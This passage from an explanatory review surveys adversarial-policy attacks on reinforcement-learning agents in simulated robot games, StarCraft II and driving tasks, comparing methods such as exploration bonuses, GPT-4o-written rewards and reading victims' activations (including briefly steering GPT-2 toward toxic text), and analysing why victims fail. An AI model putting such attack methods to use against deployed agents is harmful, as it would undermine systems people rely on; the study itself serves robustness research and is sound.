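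They also prove that a form of the update that limits how far the adversary's policy can move at once never reduces the difference in rewards. In practice, they approximate this version by replacing the limit with PPO's clipping, applied to both players' rewards.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robot games and the strategy video game StarCraft II, and reported higher win rates overall than with the basic method. They also found that the method can exploit unfairness in a game's rules even when the adversary has little influence on the victim's decisions. A higher win rate therefore doesn't always mean the victim is making worse decisions.

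### Exploration bonuses

If the adversary rarely wins at first, it may settle for the first trick that works and never find a better one. Basic PPO explores only by adding random noise to the adversary's commands. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, give it an explicit reward for exploring. Their method, IMAP (Intrinsically Motivated Adversarial Policy), maximises

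$$J(\pi_\alpha) \;=\; J_{\text{win}}(\pi_\alpha) + \tau\, J_{\text{explore}}(\pi_\alpha),$$

where $J_{\text{win}}$ measures how badly the victim does and $\tau$ sets the weight of the bonus. They tried four bonuses. In the table, $d$ is the state visitation distribution of the current adversary playing the victim.

| Bonus | Formula | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| State coverage | $-\sum_s d(s)\ln d(s)$ | Spreading play evenly over many states |
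| Policy coverage | $-\sum_s \rho(s)\ln \rho(s)$, where $\rho$ adds up $d$ over all past versions of the adversary | Reaching states that no earlier version visited much |
| Risk | $-\sum_s d(s)\,\lVert s_\nu - s^{*}\rVert$, where $s_\nu$ is the victim's own state | Drawing the victim towards a chosen state $s^{*}$, by default its starting position |
| Divergence | $\sum_s d(s)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\alpha, \bar\pi)$, where $\bar\pi$ imitates past versions of the adversary | Acting differently from before |

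State coverage and policy coverage differ in what counts as new. An adversary can score well on state coverage by repeating the same varied routine in every batch. Policy coverage measures novelty against everything visited since training began, so a repeated routine scores lower and lower.

$d$ and $\rho$ are hard to calculate when joints move continuously, so Zheng and colleagues estimate them from the distance between a state and its nearest neighbours among recorded states. A state far from all the others is in a rarely visited region, so the adversary receives a larger reward for reaching it.

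In a two-player game, the adversary can explore new positions for its own body or push the victim's body into new ones. For the coverage bonuses, Zheng and colleagues give these goals weights of $1-\xi$ and $\xi$. Their method did well with $\xi$ at 0.5 or 1. With $\xi = 0$, which leaves only the adversary's own body, its win rate in You Shall Not Pass dropped to about 60%, no better than the basic method's. By the formula, then, the gain comes from moving the victim into new states. (Their text credits the adversary's own states instead, which is hard to square with the formula.)

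A bonus can also distract the adversary from winning. Zheng and colleagues therefore set $\tau = 1/(1+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ starts at 0 and changes after each update:

$$\lambda_{k+1} \;=\; \lambda_k - \eta\,\big(J_{\text{win}}(\pi_{k+1}) - J_{\text{win}}(\pi_k)\big).$$

If an update makes the adversary worse at winning, $\lambda$ rises and the exploration bonus gets less weight. At $\lambda = 1$, the bonus has half its original weight. The step size $\eta$ sets how quickly $\lambda$ rises.

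The adversary won 83.91% of games of You Shall Not Pass with policy coverage and this adjustment, compared with 59.64% in Zheng and colleagues' own runs of the basic method. In Kick and Defend, it won 56.96% of games, compared with 47.02% with the basic method.

They report two-player results only for policy coverage. They tested the other bonuses on tasks with a single robot, using a different kind of attack that adds small errors to the robot's sensor readings. Policy coverage did best on average in these tests, but the best bonus varied a good deal between tasks. In a walking task scored up to about 1, an attack without a bonus reduced the victim's score only from 0.95 to 0.85, whereas the risk bonus reduced it to −0.04. On a task in which a humanoid has to stand up, the risk bonus had no effect, while policy coverage reduced the score from 0.99 to 0.23.

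The stronger adversary in You Shall Not Pass also behaves differently. In the runs by Zheng and colleagues, the basic method's blocker collapses and stays on the ground, while the one trained with policy coverage intercepts the runner and makes it fall. Zheng and colleagues describe the second behavior as a more natural blocking skill. It is a better attack, but it may be weaker evidence about distribution shift, because the blocker could win partly by being good at blocking, as a normal opponent does.

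*Curiosity-Driven and Victim-Aware Adversarial Policies* (2022) had already combined exploration with information about the victim. Zheng and colleagues cite a 76% win rate for it in You Shall Not Pass, but object that it requires access to the victim's value function, the estimate of future reward that the victim used during training.

### Rewards written by a language model

All these methods apply one researcher-designed objective to every victim. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, instead had the language model GPT-4o write a new reward for each task. GPT-4o receives a description of the game and the available variables, and proposes four reward functions. The attacker trains briefly with each one and records how the win rate and the parts of the reward change. GPT-4o then picks the most effective reward from these records and bases its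 next proposals on it, a process that needed no more than four rounds.

The final reward for Sumo Humans is far more detailed than a reward for winning alone. It includes points for keeping the torso high and upright, controlling the ring and unbalancing the opponent, and it penalizes energy use and long games. It puts more weight on stability early in training and shifts towards aggression as the win rate rises.

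Jiang and colleagues then look for critical states, where a bad action by the victim does the most damage. They train a separate policy to choose, at each step, whether to replace the victim's action with a random one. This policy is trained to reduce the victim's total reward while staying within a limit on the number of replacements. In You Shall Not Pass, the victim failed in 52% of games without interference, 57% with random actions at random moments, and 79% with random actions at the critical states. In further training, the adversary gets extra reward near those states if it changes the victim's observations only slightly but changes the victim's actions a lot.

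With both steps, the adversary won 65% of the time in Sumo Humans, 85% in You Shall Not Pass and 91% in Kick and Defend. Without the critical states, it won 60%, 80% and 87%, so most of the improvement over the basic method came from the reward that GPT-4o wrote. Part of the remaining gain may come from additional training.

Jiang and colleagues describe the attack as black-box, meaning it needs no access to the victim's internals. But finding critical states involves overriding the victim's actions, which an ordinary opponent can't do. Like Wu and colleagues, they also let the attacker see the victim's observations. Someone with a copy of the victim in a simulator could do both, but this attacker is more powerful than the one Gleave and colleagues considered.

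### Comparing the robot-game results

The next table lists win rates from the humanoid games. The second column shows who reported each figure, because several studies reran the basic method. The table omits Wu and colleagues' 60% average because that figure covers several games.

| Method | Reported by | You Shall Not Pass | Kick and Defend | Sumo Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Gleave and colleagues | 86% | Above normal opponents for most victims | 88%, 62% and 45% |
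| Basic | Zheng and colleagues | 60% | 47% | Not reported |
| Basic | Jiang and colleagues | 51% | 68% | 37% |
| Adversary's reward minus victim's | Jiang and colleagues | 74% | 80% | 51% |
| Policy coverage | Zheng and colleagues | 84% | 57% | Not reported |
| GPT-4o reward and critical states | Jiang and colleagues | 85% | 91% | 65% |

The basic method's win rate in You Shall Not Pass ranges from 51%, barely above a normal blocker's 47%, to 86%. That spread is as large as the biggest improvement any later method shows in this game, and no later method beats the original 86%.

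Chance in the test games can't explain this, since the standard error of an 86% win rate over 1,000 games is about one percentage point. Part of the reason may be that Gleave and colleagues reported the best of five adversaries, and training runs can differ a lot. Zheng and colleagues point out that a real attacker could also train several adversaries and use the best. Differences in training settings could matter too.

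Comparisons within a single study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between studies. In each study, the newer method did better, which is decent evidence that plain PPO with a reward for winning often misses stronger attacks. It is less clear how much of the advantage would remain if the basic method got the same total training, since the GPT-4o method, for example, trains 16 trial adversaries before the final one.

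Jiang and colleagues measured gains of 12 to 23 percentage points from subtracting the victim's reward. This is a little puzzling, because in an exactly zero-sum game that objective has the same best policy as the basic one. Either the rewards they used were not exactly zero-sum, or the new objective makes a good policy easier to find.

### Reading the victim's internal values

Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, kept the adversary's objective the same but gave it more information. At every step, their adversaries received some or all of three things: the probabilities the victim assigned to its possible actions, its estimate of future reward, and the activations in the last layer of its network. The reward estimate is useful because a higher reward for the victim means a lower one for the adversary, so it helps the adversary judge early on how well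 it is doing.

They tested this in Google Research Football, a simulated football game where each policy controls a team of 11 players. They trained 20 victims and ran each type of adversary for 50 million steps. The adversaries that could see the activations did as well after 5 million steps as ordinary ones after 50 million, and finished with better scores. In a separate experiment, an adversary that could read and alter the internal values of GPT-2, a small language model, was better at making it produce toxic text than one that could not read them.

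Neither experiment involved robot control. The football policy chooses from 19 possible actions and never has to keep a body balanced, so the tenfold saving might not carry over to humanoids. This would be easy enough to test, because the parts of the victims' networks that Gleave and colleagues recorded have only 128 activations, and adding them to the adversary's observation would not make it much longer.

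This kind of adversary also has access to the victim's next action before choosing its own. Some of its advantage may therefore come from reacting to that action, which would help even against a victim with no unusual weakness. Casper and colleagues expect the approach to be most useful to developers, who, unlike most attackers, have access to their own policies. It could also help when practice is expensive or limited.

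### Attacks in driving games and through neutral third parties

An adversary doesn't have to be the victim's opponent. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained agents that belong to neither side and take no direct part in the victim's task. These agents can affect the victim only through the shared environment.

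These agents can't see the victim's rewards, so Peng and colleagues define a reward based on the ways a victim might fail. In their experiments, the failures are damage to the victim and delay to its task, each weighted by hand. The agents also see only part of the game, so a network with memory learns from the final result of each game to estimate the reward at each step from these partial observations.

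On four StarCraft II maps, the victims' win rates dropped from 95–100% to 0–10%. The success rate fell from 100% to 12% in a simulated highway task and from 72% to 28% at a simulated intersection.

Jiang and colleagues also tested their method on three highway tasks. Their adversaries succeeded in 54% to 60% of attempts, compared with 27% to 33% for the basic method.

The StarCraft and driving results don't involve a robot controlling its joints, and the driving results are also harder to interpret. Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games partly because even the best possible policy may be exploitable in a cooperative task such as driving, where other vehicles may be able to block a car or crash into it. In the intersection test, three adversarial vehicles faced a single victim, so a lower success rate could reflect a mistake by the victim's policy or a situation that no policy could have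 handled. In You Shall Not Pass, by contrast, a better policy could easily get past a blocker lying on the floor.

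## Whether unfamiliar states are enough to make a policy fail

The common explanation for the runner's defeat is that it had rarely, if ever, met a blocker in such positions, and neural networks often do badly on inputs unlike their training data. This is plausible and easy to test. If unfamiliar states were enough to make the runner fail, any sufficiently strange opponent should beat it, including one that has learned nothing.

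### Strange opponents that have learned nothing

Gleave and colleagues tested one opponent that sends random commands to its joints and another that sends no commands. The second opponent's motors exert no force, so a humanoid body collapses.

| Game | Random or motionless opponent wins | Trained adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | Under 1% | 86% |
| Sumo Humans | Under 1% | 88%, 62% and 45% |
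| Sumo Ants | Under 1% | Does poorly |
| Kick and Defend | As often as 30% to 50% | More than normal goalkeepers against most victims |

The clearest result comes from You Shall Not Pass, where the runner almost never loses to a limp or flailing blocker. Such a blocker soon ends up on the floor, just as the adversarial blocker does. Gleave and colleagues conclude that most of their victim policies cope with unfamiliar observations unless someone has optimised those observations against them.

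The Sumo results are much weaker evidence. A humanoid that flails or goes limp falls almost at once, which ends the match, so the victim only has to stay upright for a moment. An ant, by contrast, stays on its feet if it holds its commands constant, as Gleave explained to Daniel Filan in a podcast interview about the work. A motionless ant therefore gives its opponent more time to fail. But the opponent is also an ant and just as hard to topple, so it might stay up even if its network gave poor commands.

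It is also unclear how unfamiliar the random blocker was to the runner. Self-play starts with untrained policies, so early in training the runner must have faced blockers that flailed and fell over. It may have learned to deal with them and kept some of that skill, but hundreds of millions of later training steps could equally have erased it.

In Kick and Defend, the untrained opponents did far better. This result is harder to interpret because a goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker fails to score, so some of those wins could come from ordinary misses.

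### Hiding the opponent from the victim

To test whether the runner fails because of what it observes, Gleave and colleagues replaced the blocker's position in the runner's input with a fixed value typical of the start of a game. They did not change the runner's weights. This masked runner then played the same two blockers.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
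|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% or less |

Hiding the adversary from the runner takes the runner from losing most games to winning 99% of them. This should not help if the adversary was physically blocking the runner, so the runner must be losing because of how it responds to the adversary's position.

The masked runner is also a second test of whether unfamiliar input is enough to make a policy fail. Its input places the blocker near the starting position for the whole game, even after the runner has passed that spot. Probably few training games looked like this. A blocker that stands still is only mildly unusual, but seeing one doesn't harm the runner as long as the real blocker isn't trying to stop it.

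Masking lowers the runner's win rate by 31 percentage points against the normal blocker, which it needs to see, but raises it by about 85 against the adversary. Gleave and colleagues contrast the runner with an ideal Bayesian decision-maker, which never does worse on average with more information because it can ignore whatever isn't useful. The runner evidently can't tell when to ignore the blocker. Masking is therefore useful for diagnosis but, as Gleave notes, isn't a general remedy.

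Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with zeros in place of the typical starting value. They tested victims against their own adversaries and against adversaries trained by the basic method. The table shows how often the victim won or tied.

| Game | Guo and colleagues' adversary: victim sees it | Victim blinded | Basic adversary: victim sees it | Victim blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 26% | 98% | 48% | 97% |
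| Kick and Defend | 14% | 94% | 45% | 97% |
| Sumo Humans | 53% | 67% | 65% | 68% |
| Sumo Ants | 86% | 87% | 91% | 95% |

The result in You Shall Not Pass is almost the same as the original, which is reassuring because the basic method's win rates vary so much between studies. The recovery in Kick and Defend is similar.

These figures also help explain why untrained goalkeepers win so often. A blinded kicker loses only 3% to 6% of its games against goalkeepers that lie on the ground without trying to block the ball. Random and motionless goalkeepers don't try to block it either, yet they win as many as 30% to 50% of games against kickers that can see them. Ordinary misses probably explain only a small part of this. The rest seems to be the harm that the common explanation predicts from an opponent that is merely strange. The comparison is rough because Guo and colleagues count ties, may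 have used a different kicker, and did not test blinded kickers against random goalkeepers, whose flailing could sometimes stop the ball. Still, it suggests that the kickers are considerably less robust to strange opponents than the runner is.

In Sumo Humans, blinding the victim barely helps it, possibly because a low, stable opponent is physically hard to beat whether or not the victim can see it. Another possible reason is that a wrestler has to find its opponent, so blinding may remove the confusion but cause a problem of about the same size. Blinding works best as a test in games that the victim can win without looking, such as running past an opponent that is lying down.

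Blinding the victim could fix little in Sumo Ants. Guo and colleagues' adversary learned to jump to the ground without touching the victim, which is a draw under their version of the rules and need not involve any mistake by the victim's network. Draws count in the victim's favour in the table, so the victim appears to do well even when the adversary has stopped it from winning.

Blinding the adversary instead could show whether it has to react to the victim from moment to moment. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) describes adversaries that receive predictions from a network trained to imitate the victim. When their observations of the victim were replaced with zeros, these adversaries generally did better against it than blinded adversaries trained by other methods. But they still received the imitator's predictions, so this doesn't show that a fixed routine would be enough. Recording the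 adversary's movements in one game and replaying them in another would be a cleaner test.

### What happens inside the victim's network

The controls depend on a random opponent being about as unfamiliar to the victim as the adversary is. Gleave and colleagues checked this by recording the victim's activations, the values of the units in its network, at each time step. They recorded two layers of 64 units, or 128 numbers per step.

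For one victim in each game, they recorded 20,000 steps of play against each of several opponents. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture model to the activations from games against one normal opponent. The model describes where those activations tend to lie as a weighted sum of 20 bell-shaped clouds in 128 dimensions:

$$p(h) \;=\; \sum_{k=1}^{20} w_k\, \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k).$$

Here $h$ is a list of 128 activations, $\mu_k$ is the centre of cloud $k$, $\Sigma_k$ describes the cloud's width and tilt, and $w_k$ is its share of the total. Gleave and colleagues tried between 5 and 80 clouds and chose 20 because it gave the best fit for most victims, judged partly on data not used to fit the model. They could then calculate how likely any new activations would be in games against the normal opponent.

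The adversary produced the least likely activations, and the random opponent produced activations only slightly more likely. Other normal opponents, trained from different random starting points, mostly produced activations almost as likely as those from further games against the original normal opponent. The exception was Sumo Humans, where these other normal opponents produced activations as unlikely as the random opponent did.

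In the interview with Filan, Gleave said the victim's activations were much more likely against the random opponent than against the adversary, and he took this as a sign that the adversary does more than take the victim off its usual distribution. The paper describes them as only slightly more likely, which is probably the safer description to rely on. It also makes a stronger case against the common explanation that unfamiliar states are enough to make a policy fail. In You Shall Not Pass, the runner's activations are nearly as unusual against the random blocker as against the adversary, yet the runner loses under 1% of games to the random blocker and 86% to the adversary.

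The Sumo Humans exception supports the same conclusion. Gleave told Filan that the normal wrestlers had quite different win rates against one another, which suggests that they fight differently. An unfamiliar style can evidently produce activations as unlikely as those produced by random flailing, even though a competent wrestler poses a very different problem. An alarm based on activation likelihood could therefore confuse the two.

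Likelihood can also exaggerate differences. Suppose 128 independent activations follow a single Gaussian distribution, and each shifts by half a standard deviation, a modest change in any one of them. The average log-likelihood then drops by $128 \times 0.5^2/2 = 16$, which makes the activations about nine million times less likely. A very low likelihood shows that the activations have changed, but not whether the change affects the robot's commands.

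The model also covers only games against one fully trained opponent. Activations that are unlikely in those games may have been common earlier in the victim's training, so the model can't show whether the victim had faced similar situations before.

A runner that is already falling has unusual joint readings, which produce unusual activations whatever the blocker is doing. Some of the low likelihood of the runner's activations against the adversary could therefore be a result of the falls rather than a cause of them. This is less of a concern for the random blocker, since the runner stays up often enough to win nearly every game. The falls could even explain the small gap between the two opponents, though Gleave and colleagues did not separate the steps before a stumble from those after it.

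They also mapped the activations from 5,000 steps against each opponent using t-SNE, a method that plots each list of numbers as a point on a flat page and tries to keep similar lists close together. For one Kick and Defend victim, the points for the adversary, the random opponent and the normal opponent occupy clearly separate areas. The adversary's points are the most spread out, followed by the random opponent's.

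The separation agrees with the mixture model. The spread is weaker evidence because t-SNE can stretch or shrink distances between groups of points. The maps also depend on perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours used to place each point. Gleave and colleagues tried eight values from 5 to 1,000 and chose 250 because it gave the clearest picture. That is reasonable for an illustration, but it means the argument shouldn't rely much on the picture.

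### Winning with a smaller shift

So far, the question has been whether a large shift is enough to beat a victim. Liu and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs one. They used RoboSumo, a simulated wrestling game between many-legged robots, and gave the attacker only partial control of the opponent. At each step, the opponent's action came from the mixture

$$\pi_\alpha \;=\; (1-\varepsilon)\,\hat\pi_\alpha + \varepsilon\,\tilde\pi_\alpha,$$

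where $\hat\pi_\alpha$ is the normal policy, $\tilde\pi_\alpha$ is the attacker's, and $\varepsilon$ is the attack budget. With a budget of 0.2, the attacker controls one step in five on average and the opponent wrestles normally the rest of the time.

Liu and colleagues compared the victim's observations under a limited attacker with a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and an unrestricted attacker ($\varepsilon = 1$) with the same success rate. The limited attacker shifted the distribution of the victim's main observations much less. The visitation bound does not imply this result, because with a budget of 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.99 it allows a shift of any size.

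They also measured the shift for budgets of 0.3, 0.7 and 1 in three versions of the game, with ant, bug and spider bodies. Their main measure was the squared Wasserstein-2 distance:

$$W_2^2(P, Q) \;=\; \min\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - y\rVert^2,$$

where $x$ is an observation from distribution $P$, $y$ is one from $Q$, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing them up. It measures how far the observations have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Total variation treats any two different states as completely different, but this distance counts a slightly raised leg as a small change. The limited attackers produced significantly smaller shifts by this measure, and two other measures of distance gave the same picture.

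An opponent can therefore beat a victim without a large overall shift. There are several reasons not to conclude more than that from this result.

Liu and colleagues chose a limited attacker and an unrestricted one with equal success rates so that they could compare the shifts fairly. The match doesn't mean that the limited attacker is as strong as the best unrestricted one. They report that smaller budgets make the attack harder to notice but also less successful.

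A competent wrestler controls the limited attacker's body for four steps in five, and it would win some matches without confusing its opponent. So even if the two attackers win equally often, the limited one may rely more on ordinary skill. Comparing each attacker's win rate with the normal opponent's would give a better idea of how much damage comes from the attack itself.

An average can also hide a few extreme states. In a hypothetical example, one attacker moves 2% of the victim's observations by 5 units and leaves the rest alone, while another moves every observation by 1 unit in the same direction. The squared distance is at most 0.5 for the first attacker and 1 for the second, so the first causes the smaller shift by this measure even though it produces more unusual states. A limited attacker could keep the match looking normal and still put the victim in a very unusual position for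 the few steps that decide it.

Liu and colleagues compared only inputs that vary a lot, reasoning that the others matter less. But a small change in an input that hardly varies in normal play could still have a large effect. Their lists of the ten most variable inputs, a cruder guide than the distances, are also mixed. For the bug, the list from normal play shares eight inputs with the limited attacker's list and five with the unrestricted attacker's. For the ant it shares nine with each, and for the spider six with each.

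### A case where wider practice removed the weakness

The best evidence for the common explanation comes from a much simpler task. In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lim and Soh (2022) trained a robot to carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated human walked on the other side of a road. Neither could cross the road, so the human could affect the robot only by being seen. The robot's input included only two coordinates for the human's position, and they were irrelevant to the task.

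Lim and Soh trained five robots with PPO alongside a human who took random steps. The robots scored close to the maximum of 6 with this partner. Lim and Soh then trained three adversarial humans against each robot and tested each pairing 30 times. They report that the robots' average scores fell by up to 126%, which put the lowest average below zero. The affected robots usually stopped moving when the human loitered near the edge of the map. In one typical failure, the robot stopped on its way to the second box and stayed there until time ran out.

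A human who takes random steps tends to stay in one area, so the robots had rarely encountered one near the edge of the map. Lim and Soh therefore trained new robots with a human who covered much more of the map by walking in one direction for 5 to 15 steps before turning. These robots were not vulnerable, and their lowest average score across 75 robot-adversary pairings was 5.27.

One would expect this result if unfamiliarity were the cause. The evidence would be stronger if it were clear that Lim and Soh had trained new adversaries against the new robots. If they reused the old ones, the result shows only that the old attacks stopped working. The new robots had not learned to ignore the human, since their networks still gave weight to the human's position.

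Unfamiliar states were not always harmful in this task. Some adversaries seriously hurt the robot's performance, while others trained against the same robot did not. Training against a robot is a good way to find harmful states, but those states can also harm other robots. In one case, an adversary reduced the average score of a robot it had never trained against by 6.05 points.

One way to reconcile the experiments is that a policy's worst mistakes are likely to survive in states it rarely visited in training. The policy may still behave sensibly in most of those states because what it learned elsewhere carries over. In You Shall Not Pass, a random blocker wanders through strange positions and seldom reaches a harmful one, while the adversary has its whole training run to find the harmful positions and learn to return to them.

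### Features that are easy to manipulate

None of this explains why certain positions are harmful. Gleave's best guess, as he told Filan, is that self-play trains a policy to rely on any feature that helps it beat its usual opponents. For example, the direction a goalkeeper is facing may predict which way it will dive, so the kicker learns to step the other way. A goalkeeper lying in a contorted position could push this feature far beyond its normal range. The kicker's normally useful sidestep would then become large enough to unbalance it.

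The masking results fit this explanation well. Seeing the blocker's position helps the runner against the normal blocker but makes it fail against the adversary. The activation results also fit, but they don't show whether the cause is one feature with an extreme value or an unusual combination of ordinary values. A more direct test would be to reset chosen activations to their normal values during a game against the adversary and see which resets keep the runner standing.

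The attack by Wu and colleagues provides some indirect support. Besides rewarding the adversary for changing the victim's action, it penalizes the adversary for changing the victim's observation. The extra term is

$$\lVert \hat a_\nu - a_\nu \rVert_1 \;-\; \lVert \hat o_\nu - o_\nu \rVert_1,$$

where $a_\nu$ and $o_\nu$ are the victim's next action and observation if the adversary acts as before, and $\hat a_\nu$ and $\hat o_\nu$ are the ones that follow if it does something different. The adversary scores best when a small change in what the victim sees produces a large change in what it does. It won more often than the basic method's adversary, which suggests that oversensitive responses are worth looking for. But the penalty applies to one step at a time, so many small changes could still add up to a very strange state. The method also differs from the basic one in other ways, and the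 gain might come from those.

### The number of inputs the opponent controls

Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is easier to attack when the opponent controls more of its inputs. They point to Sumo, where the adversaries did much better against humanoids than against ants, which receive fewer numbers about the opponent's joints. But humanoids also fall over much more easily, as Gleave acknowledged in the interview. Filan proposed separating the two explanations by having an ant attack a humanoid.

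Gleave also suspected that an attack would be hard in a simple environment where the opponent controls only two coordinates. Lim and Soh later found that two coordinates were enough to freeze a robot, though controlling more may still help an attacker.

### Contact, and one mistake followed by a fall

Physical contact can't explain the original result in You Shall Not Pass, where the adversary never touches the runner and masking restores the runner's performance. Contact is also impossible in Lim and Soh's task. It remains a serious possible explanation in Sumo Humans, where blinding the victim made little difference in Guo and colleagues' tests.

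Alternatively, the adversary may need to cause only one bad step, after which the runner falls no matter what the adversary does next. Masking can't test this, because a runner that never sees the adversary doesn't take that first bad step.

The Sumo players coped reasonably well with simulated wind, so a random disturbance doesn't necessarily lead to a fall. A mistake at a critical moment could still do more damage than a random push. To test whether one bad step is enough, an experimenter could let the runner see the adversary until the runner first stumbles, then hide the adversary from its observations. If the runner usually recovered, the adversary would have to keep disrupting it to make it fall. If the runner fell anyway, its poor control of its own body would be a large part of the problem.

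Lim and Soh's robots cannot fall over, but they still froze. This kind of failure therefore does not require a fall, although falling makes the consequences of a mistake much worse.

Lim and Soh also ask whether the weakness comes from neural-network policies in general or from PPO in particular. The humanoid victims and the box-carrying robots all learned with PPO, so these experiments can't show which is responsible. Training the same networks with a different algorithm and attacking them in the same way would be a straightforward test.

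## Why self-play leaves weak states undiscovered

The adversaries needed less than 3% as much training as their victims, partly because a fixed opponent is easier to learn against. But the runner's self-play opponent was also trained to beat it, for far longer, and the weakness remained.

### Opponents from a single training run

In self-play, a runner meets only versions of one blocker. Each version is a slightly adjusted copy of the one before, so they tend to move in similar ways and lead the runner into similar states. Using older versions as opponents adds some variety, but they all come from the same training run.

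Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much policies come to depend on the partner they trained with. In their main task, Laser Tag, two players move around a small grid of which they see only part, and a player scores a point by hitting the other twice with a light beam. Lanctot and colleagues repeated the same training several times, changing only the random seed. They then paired player 1 from each run with player 2 from every run. Their measure, joint-policy correlation, is based on the proportional loss

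$$R_- \;=\; \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D},$$

where $\bar D$ is the average score of pairs that trained together and $\bar O$ is the average score of pairs from different runs.

| Task | Trained together | From different runs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser Tag, first map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% |
| Laser Tag, second map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 61% |
| Laser Tag, third map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% |
| Gathering apples | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
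| Finding a path | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2% |

The paper reports 62.5% for the second map, but its own averages give 61%. The loss almost disappears in the last two tasks, presumably because the players have little need to respond to each other. When Lanctot and colleagues trained each player against a mixture of policies instead of a single partner, the Laser Tag losses fell to 5.5%, 8.2% and 15%, which is good evidence that a lack of variety among partners caused most of the problem.

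The result doesn't transfer directly to the robots, though. The scores add up both players' points, and players lose no points for being tagged, so a low total means few tags, not that one player beat the other badly. The Laser Tag players also trained only against their partner's current version, never older ones. Gleave and colleagues argue that their own victims are not specialized to their training partners in this way, because they beat a range of opponents. That is reasonable for Sumo and for Kick and Defend, but You Shall Not Pass had only one trained pair, so they had no normal blocker from another run to test the runner against.

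Training against more varied opponents can also produce slightly weaker players. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a card game, compares training against the current policy with training against saved earlier versions. With PPO, the players trained against the current policy won more often in all three comparisons, by 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points. The paper attributes this to the sharper learning signal from an equally strong opponent, but adds that variety might improve robustness in longer training. The simulated humanoids of Bansal and colleagues did much better when they also trained against older opponents, so the best choice evidently depends on the game.

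*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes a compromise called prioritised fictitious self-play, which draws opponents from a pool of saved policies and favours the ones hardest to beat. This should reduce forgetting, but it can't expose a runner to a blocker that fights from the floor unless some blocker in the pool already does so.

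### Local equilibria

A pair of policies is in a local equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing its policy slightly, even though a large change might help. PPO changes a policy in small steps, so self-play can get stuck at such a point.

The win rates in You Shall Not Pass suggest how self-play could miss these states. A limp or flailing blocker almost never wins, a normal one wins about half its games, and the adversary wins most of them. If a standing blocker starts falling over more often, it will probably fall in ways that don't disrupt the runner at first and win less, so training teaches it to stay upright again. The adversary began with random weights and lost almost every game, so any pose that occasionally made the runner stumble was an improvement.

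This explanation is inferred from three measured win rates. Nobody has tested the behaviors in between, and with 17 powered joints, there may be a series of small policy changes that takes the blocker from standing to lying down without ever lowering its win rate. Still, Gleave and colleagues make a similar argument. They expect their attack to work even against a policy in a local equilibrium, because an adversary that starts from random weights probably starts outside the region where training would lead it back to normal play.

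Their results show that the runner and its partner were not in a true equilibrium. The two policies may have been in a local one, or they may still have been changing when training stopped. Training an adversary from the normal blocker's weights could help tell which. If the adversary stayed upright and barely improved, that would suggest a local equilibrium.

Self-play provably reaches a Nash equilibrium only if the learning algorithm eventually finds the best response to the opponents it faces (Czempin and Gleave, 2022, *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*). Deep reinforcement learning may never find that response, either because training gets stuck or because the network can't represent the best policy.

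The problem extends beyond the older robot policies. In the experiments in *Reinforcement Learning*, newly trained PPO opponents eventually won more than half their games against policies from every two-player training method tested, including methods that train against a pool of opponents.

### Games without a best player

Even if every new version of a policy beats the one before it, the policy may not be getting better overall. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, call a game transitive if each player $v$ has a rating $f(v)$ and the result of a match depends only on the difference:

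$$\phi(v, w) \;=\; f(v) - f(w).$$

In a transitive game, a player that beats its previous version also beats every opponent that version could beat, so self-play makes steady progress.

Rock-paper-scissors has no such ratings. With 1 for a win, the scores of paper against rock, scissors against paper and rock against scissors add up to 3. If ratings existed, the same sum would be

$$\big(f(P)-f(R)\big) + \big(f(S)-f(P)\big) + \big(f(R)-f(S)\big) \;=\; 0.$$

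A self-play learner that starts with rock will switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the previous one every time, but at any stage an opponent could have beaten the learner just as reliably.

Training against older versions helps in rock-paper-scissors once all three moves have been played, because an equal mixture of them breaks even against any opponent. But if nobody has played scissors yet, paper beats or ties every known player, and the game appears to have a simple ranking. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that results from a limited set of players can't rule out a hidden cycle of this kind. A runner that beats every past blocker may therefore still lose to a blocker unlike any it has faced.

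The masking experiment shows that You Shall Not Pass contains a cycle. The adversary beats the normal runner, the normal runner narrowly beats the normal blocker, the normal blocker usually beats the masked runner, and the masked runner beats the adversary. No single rating can rank the two runners, because each does better than the other against a different blocker.

As in rock-paper-scissors, mixing reduces the damage. If a runner chose at random before each game, playing normally 66% of the time and masked 34% of the time, it would win about 43% of games against either blocker. The normal runner's worst result is 14%. (This is arithmetic from the win rates in the masking experiment, and an attacker could train a new adversary against the mixture.)

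Gleave and colleagues find the cycle surprising because these games seem transitive, since professional footballers and sumo wrestlers reliably beat amateurs. They recommend caution in using self-play even in games that seem transitive.

### How many inputs the opponent controls

These causes explain how a weak state could survive training, but not why some victims are much harder to attack than others. The number of inputs the opponent controls could account for some of that difference, as Gleave and colleagues suggest, and researchers have found a similar pattern in several studies of image classifiers.

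A simplified model shows why this might be true. Suppose that a victim's command is a weighted sum of its inputs, and that the opponent can shift $n$ of them by up to $\delta$ each. By choosing the worst direction for every input, the opponent can change the command by

$$\delta \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|,$$

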